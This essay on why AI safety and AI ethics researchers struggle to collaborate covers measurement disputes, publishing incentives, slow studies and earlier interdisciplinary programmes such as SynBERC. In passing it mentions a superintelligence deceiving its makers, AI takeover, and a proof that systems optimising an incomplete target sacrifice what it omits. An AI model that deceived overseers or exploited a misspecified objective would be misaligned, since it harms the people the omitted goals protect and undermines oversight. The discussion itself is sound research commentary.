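Even people who agree on a definition may disagree about what would prove a claim. At Stanford, some participants worried that researchers turn social ideas into formulas too early. Their example was intersectionality, the idea that a black woman can face harms that neither black men nor white women face. An engineer might measure a program's error rate for every combination of race and gender. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether a woman the program wrongly rejects can appeal, or whether anyone would believe her.

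Engineers have the opposite complaint, that they can't tell what to change in the model when ethics researchers ask for "justice" or "inclusivity". Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Both complaints are fair, and researchers can only answer them by turning concepts into measurements, which is slow work.

The two communities also tolerate different kinds of speculation. A researcher who shows that a company's software has rejected qualified women has actual cases as evidence. There are no such cases of a superintelligence deceiving its makers, so people who worry about this have to reason from weaker systems and theory. Some critics regard this as science fiction. Jha and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree, because predicting how a chatbot will affect a whole society also involves guesswork.

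But at Stanford, Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a formal safety argument to make a case that social researchers would like. He and Simon Zhuang had studied systems that pursue a target that omits something the user cares about. They found that, under their assumptions, such a system eventually sacrifices whatever the target omits. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the same mathematics applies if the target omits a person.

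Suppose a social network's software divides 90 units of effort equally among accurate news, entertainment and protection from harassment. If its developers leave protection from harassment out of the target, the software can score higher by moving those 30 units to news and entertainment. People who face harassment then lose the protection they had. Some in the audience doubted that the proof applies to real systems, since it assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another. If harassment drives away the users who provide the entertainment, for example, the software may score higher by keeping some protection.

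### Who gets published and hired

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told the workshop that the community has its own terminology, important texts, careers advice and prize competitions, and close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The community also publishes on the AI Alignment Forum, which serves as a substitute for a journal and accepts contributions only from people its moderators regard as experts.

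Posting work on forums helps the safety community share ideas quickly, but it gives outsiders little reason to join in. A young sociologist might get excellent comments on a forum post within a week, but her department might give her no credit for it when she applies for a permanent job. If she publishes in a sociology journal instead, engineers may never see the paper. A safety researcher who spends a year meeting sociologists' standards won't be writing the machine learning papers that employers in his field expect.

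There may also be fewer jobs for social scientists than they think. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is the best-known call for them to join the field. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computational cognitive scientist called Vael argues that people have read that call too broadly. Vael thinks it described a job for a few researchers with doctorates who run large experiments on people, write code and can work with machine learning teams. There were perhaps zero to two such openings a year. One applicant for such a job at DeepMind reported that early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on human subjects.

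Vael had the right background for experiments in which people stand in for AI systems, but didn't want to do them. Vael had chosen psychology to learn about people, and these experiments are "not really about understanding how humans work". So a job at a company may not give a social scientist questions that interest her.

Vael's reading of the 2019 paper seems right for the debate experiments, which needed exactly those skills. But Irving and Askell also called for economists and political scientists, so the catchy title isn't the only reason for the broader reading. A critic quoted in the post objects, more convincingly, that Vael confuses the number of jobs with the amount of work that needs doing. One commenter, admittedly not an expert, guesses that the area could use more than 5,000 social researchers over the next 30 years. Another had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government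 and found the sociologists on those teams "massively useful".

The estimate of zero to two openings also looks out of date, because the AI Security Institute and the Anthropic Institute now support social research. But the warning still applies to graduates who expect an anthropology degree alone to get them onto a technical safety team.

### Studies that finish after the model has gone

Social research is slow. Suppose a trial of an AI tutor takes six months, analysis three and peer review nine. If the developer releases a new model every four months, there will be four newer models by the time the paper is published. The developer can then say, perhaps truthfully, that it has already fixed any problem the trial found.

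Researchers discussed this problem in September 2025 at a workshop on how people and AI systems can work together. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez et al., 2026) reports that the workshop had 70 participants from 43 institutions in eight countries, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. The barrier they named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI interact. Psychologists have studied human teams for decades, but AI systems change so quickly that researchers struggle to build a similar theory for teams that include them.

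Participants also said they wanted to study AI in real workplaces, but companies hold most of the data. Another barrier they named was the lack of agreed measures, good records of people using AI, and studies that follow the same people for a long time.

The participants had all applied to an interdisciplinary workshop, so they can't tell us much about people who would never go to one. Chen and colleagues also don't report how many participants named each barrier. The list still shows what stops people who already want to work together.

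Mixed teams also face the ordinary problems of working in groups. Chen and colleagues cite classic experiments in which groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member has. A team with nine engineers and one economist is therefore likely to neglect the knowledge that makes the economist valuable. Teams do better when members know who is expert in what, but learning this takes time together, which constant reorganisation and tight release schedules make harder to find.

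One way to cope with the pace is to study people's weaknesses as supervisors, which Irving and Askell expected to outlast any particular algorithm.

### Disagreement about which harms matter most

Some of the separation is deliberate. Many ethics researchers accept what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that worrying about future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI harms today. Jha and colleagues reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must think it unlikely.

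The probability a researcher assigns to a takeover matters a great deal, but less than Jha and colleagues claim. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, someone who puts the chance at 10% expects 800 million deaths on average, while someone who puts it at one in 100,000 expects 80,000. They could share every moral belief and still recommend very different budgets. But a researcher might think a takeover fairly likely and still work on biased hiring software, because she knows how to fix it.

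The distraction argument also depends on the assumption that the two kinds of work compete, as they do when a foundation has only one grant to give. But they may not compete if a frightening report about superintelligence leads a government to fund a regulator that also checks hiring software.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways people can deal with the conflict: attack the other side, ignore it, coexist politely while each side does its own work, or look for problems to solve together while admitting what they can't agree on. OpenAI's 2023 announcement, which gave machine learning to one team and left "related" problems to others, looks like polite coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer joint problem-solving, which seems sensible, but their comparison of abstracts shows only that some subjects overlap. They don't test whether working together produces better results.

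### Three earlier attempts

Scientists have tried to bring social researchers into new fields before, and these attempts help to show which barriers matter most.

The largest was the ethical, legal and social programme of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The project's two American funders set aside 3 to 5% of their genome budgets for it, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the National Institutes of Health. The programme paid for hundreds of studies on topics such as genetic privacy and consent, and it gave many bioethicists a career in the field, which shows that money can overcome the lack of jobs.

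The programme's influence is disputed. Supporters point to the 2008 law that bans genetic discrimination by American employers and health insurers, which drew on years of such research. But the law came 18 years after the programme began, and many other people campaigned for it. Critics complained that the researchers had no power over policy and that their money came from the agencies whose science they were supposed to question. The researchers worked mostly in universities, and the sequencing carried on much the same whatever they found.

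The synthetic biology centre SynBERC tried to bring technical and social researchers closer. Synthetic biologists redesign living cells, for instance to make drugs. The centre opened in 2006, with its headquarters at Berkeley, and made "human practices" one of its main research areas alongside the engineering. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow, who helped lead this work, wanted to influence research while biologists were still designing it, rather than comment on the consequences later.

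The collaboration went badly, and by 2011 Rabinow no longer led the group. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), he and Gaymon Bennett complain that the biologists were largely indifferent to their work. The centre's leaders and funder had wanted more practical help, especially with safety and security. Both accounts may be right. A biologist who wants a plan for preventing accidents may not see the use of an anthropologist who questions what the laboratory is for. Rabinow's colleagues had little reason to listen to him, even though his office was close to the science.

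In the 2000s, Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, spent about three years in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. He later led a project that placed doctoral students in about 20 laboratories, usually for 12 weeks each. The students met regularly with scientists to discuss a decision the scientists were making at the time, including what had prompted it, what the alternatives were, and who each one might affect.

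Fisher and his colleagues report that these conversations led scientists to change some materials, experiments and safety practices without slowing the research. This is encouraging because the outsiders had no formal power. But the laboratories had agreed to take part, and the people who asked the questions also reported the results. Most of the changes were modest, and none required anyone to give up a profitable product.

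### Choosing between access and independence

The three attempts compare roughly like this:

| Attempt | Access to the science | Independence | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome programme | Limited, mostly from universities | Free to choose topics, but paid by the genome agencies | Research and advice that fed into later policy |
| SynBERC's human practices group | Close, inside the centre | Low, since the centre's leaders could change its role | A dispute about what the group was for |
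| Fisher's laboratory studies | Close, but for a limited time | Fairly high, since the researchers had outside funding | Small changes to daily work |

Fisher's arrangement is the easiest to copy. A psychologist with university funding could spend three months with the team that collects ratings for a chatbot and ask the engineers each week why they chose those raters, what the instructions left out and what they would do if two groups disagreed. She would need access to internal data, freedom to publish anything that wasn't secret or dangerous, and a job to return to.

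This would probably improve many small decisions, but it wouldn't give her a say in whether the company releases the model. At SynBERC, even a permanent group couldn't change the centre's direction.

AI companies also differ from these laboratories in ways that make access harder. Public agencies paid for most of this earlier work, so a government could attach conditions to the money, as Congress did. A private AI company can change its promises, and no law required OpenAI to keep its pledge of computing power for superalignment. The genome project also quickly released its data for anyone, including critics, to study without permission, but AI companies keep their most capable models secret.

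In one respect, though, the prospects for collaboration are better in AI than in genetics. A geneticist could ignore an ethicist's findings about privacy and still sequence the human genome correctly. An engineer who trains a model on human raters' judgements can't ignore psychologists as safely, because the raters' mistakes become part of the model. This gives AI companies a practical reason to work with people who study human judgement, but much less reason to work with sociologists who study people who never use the product.
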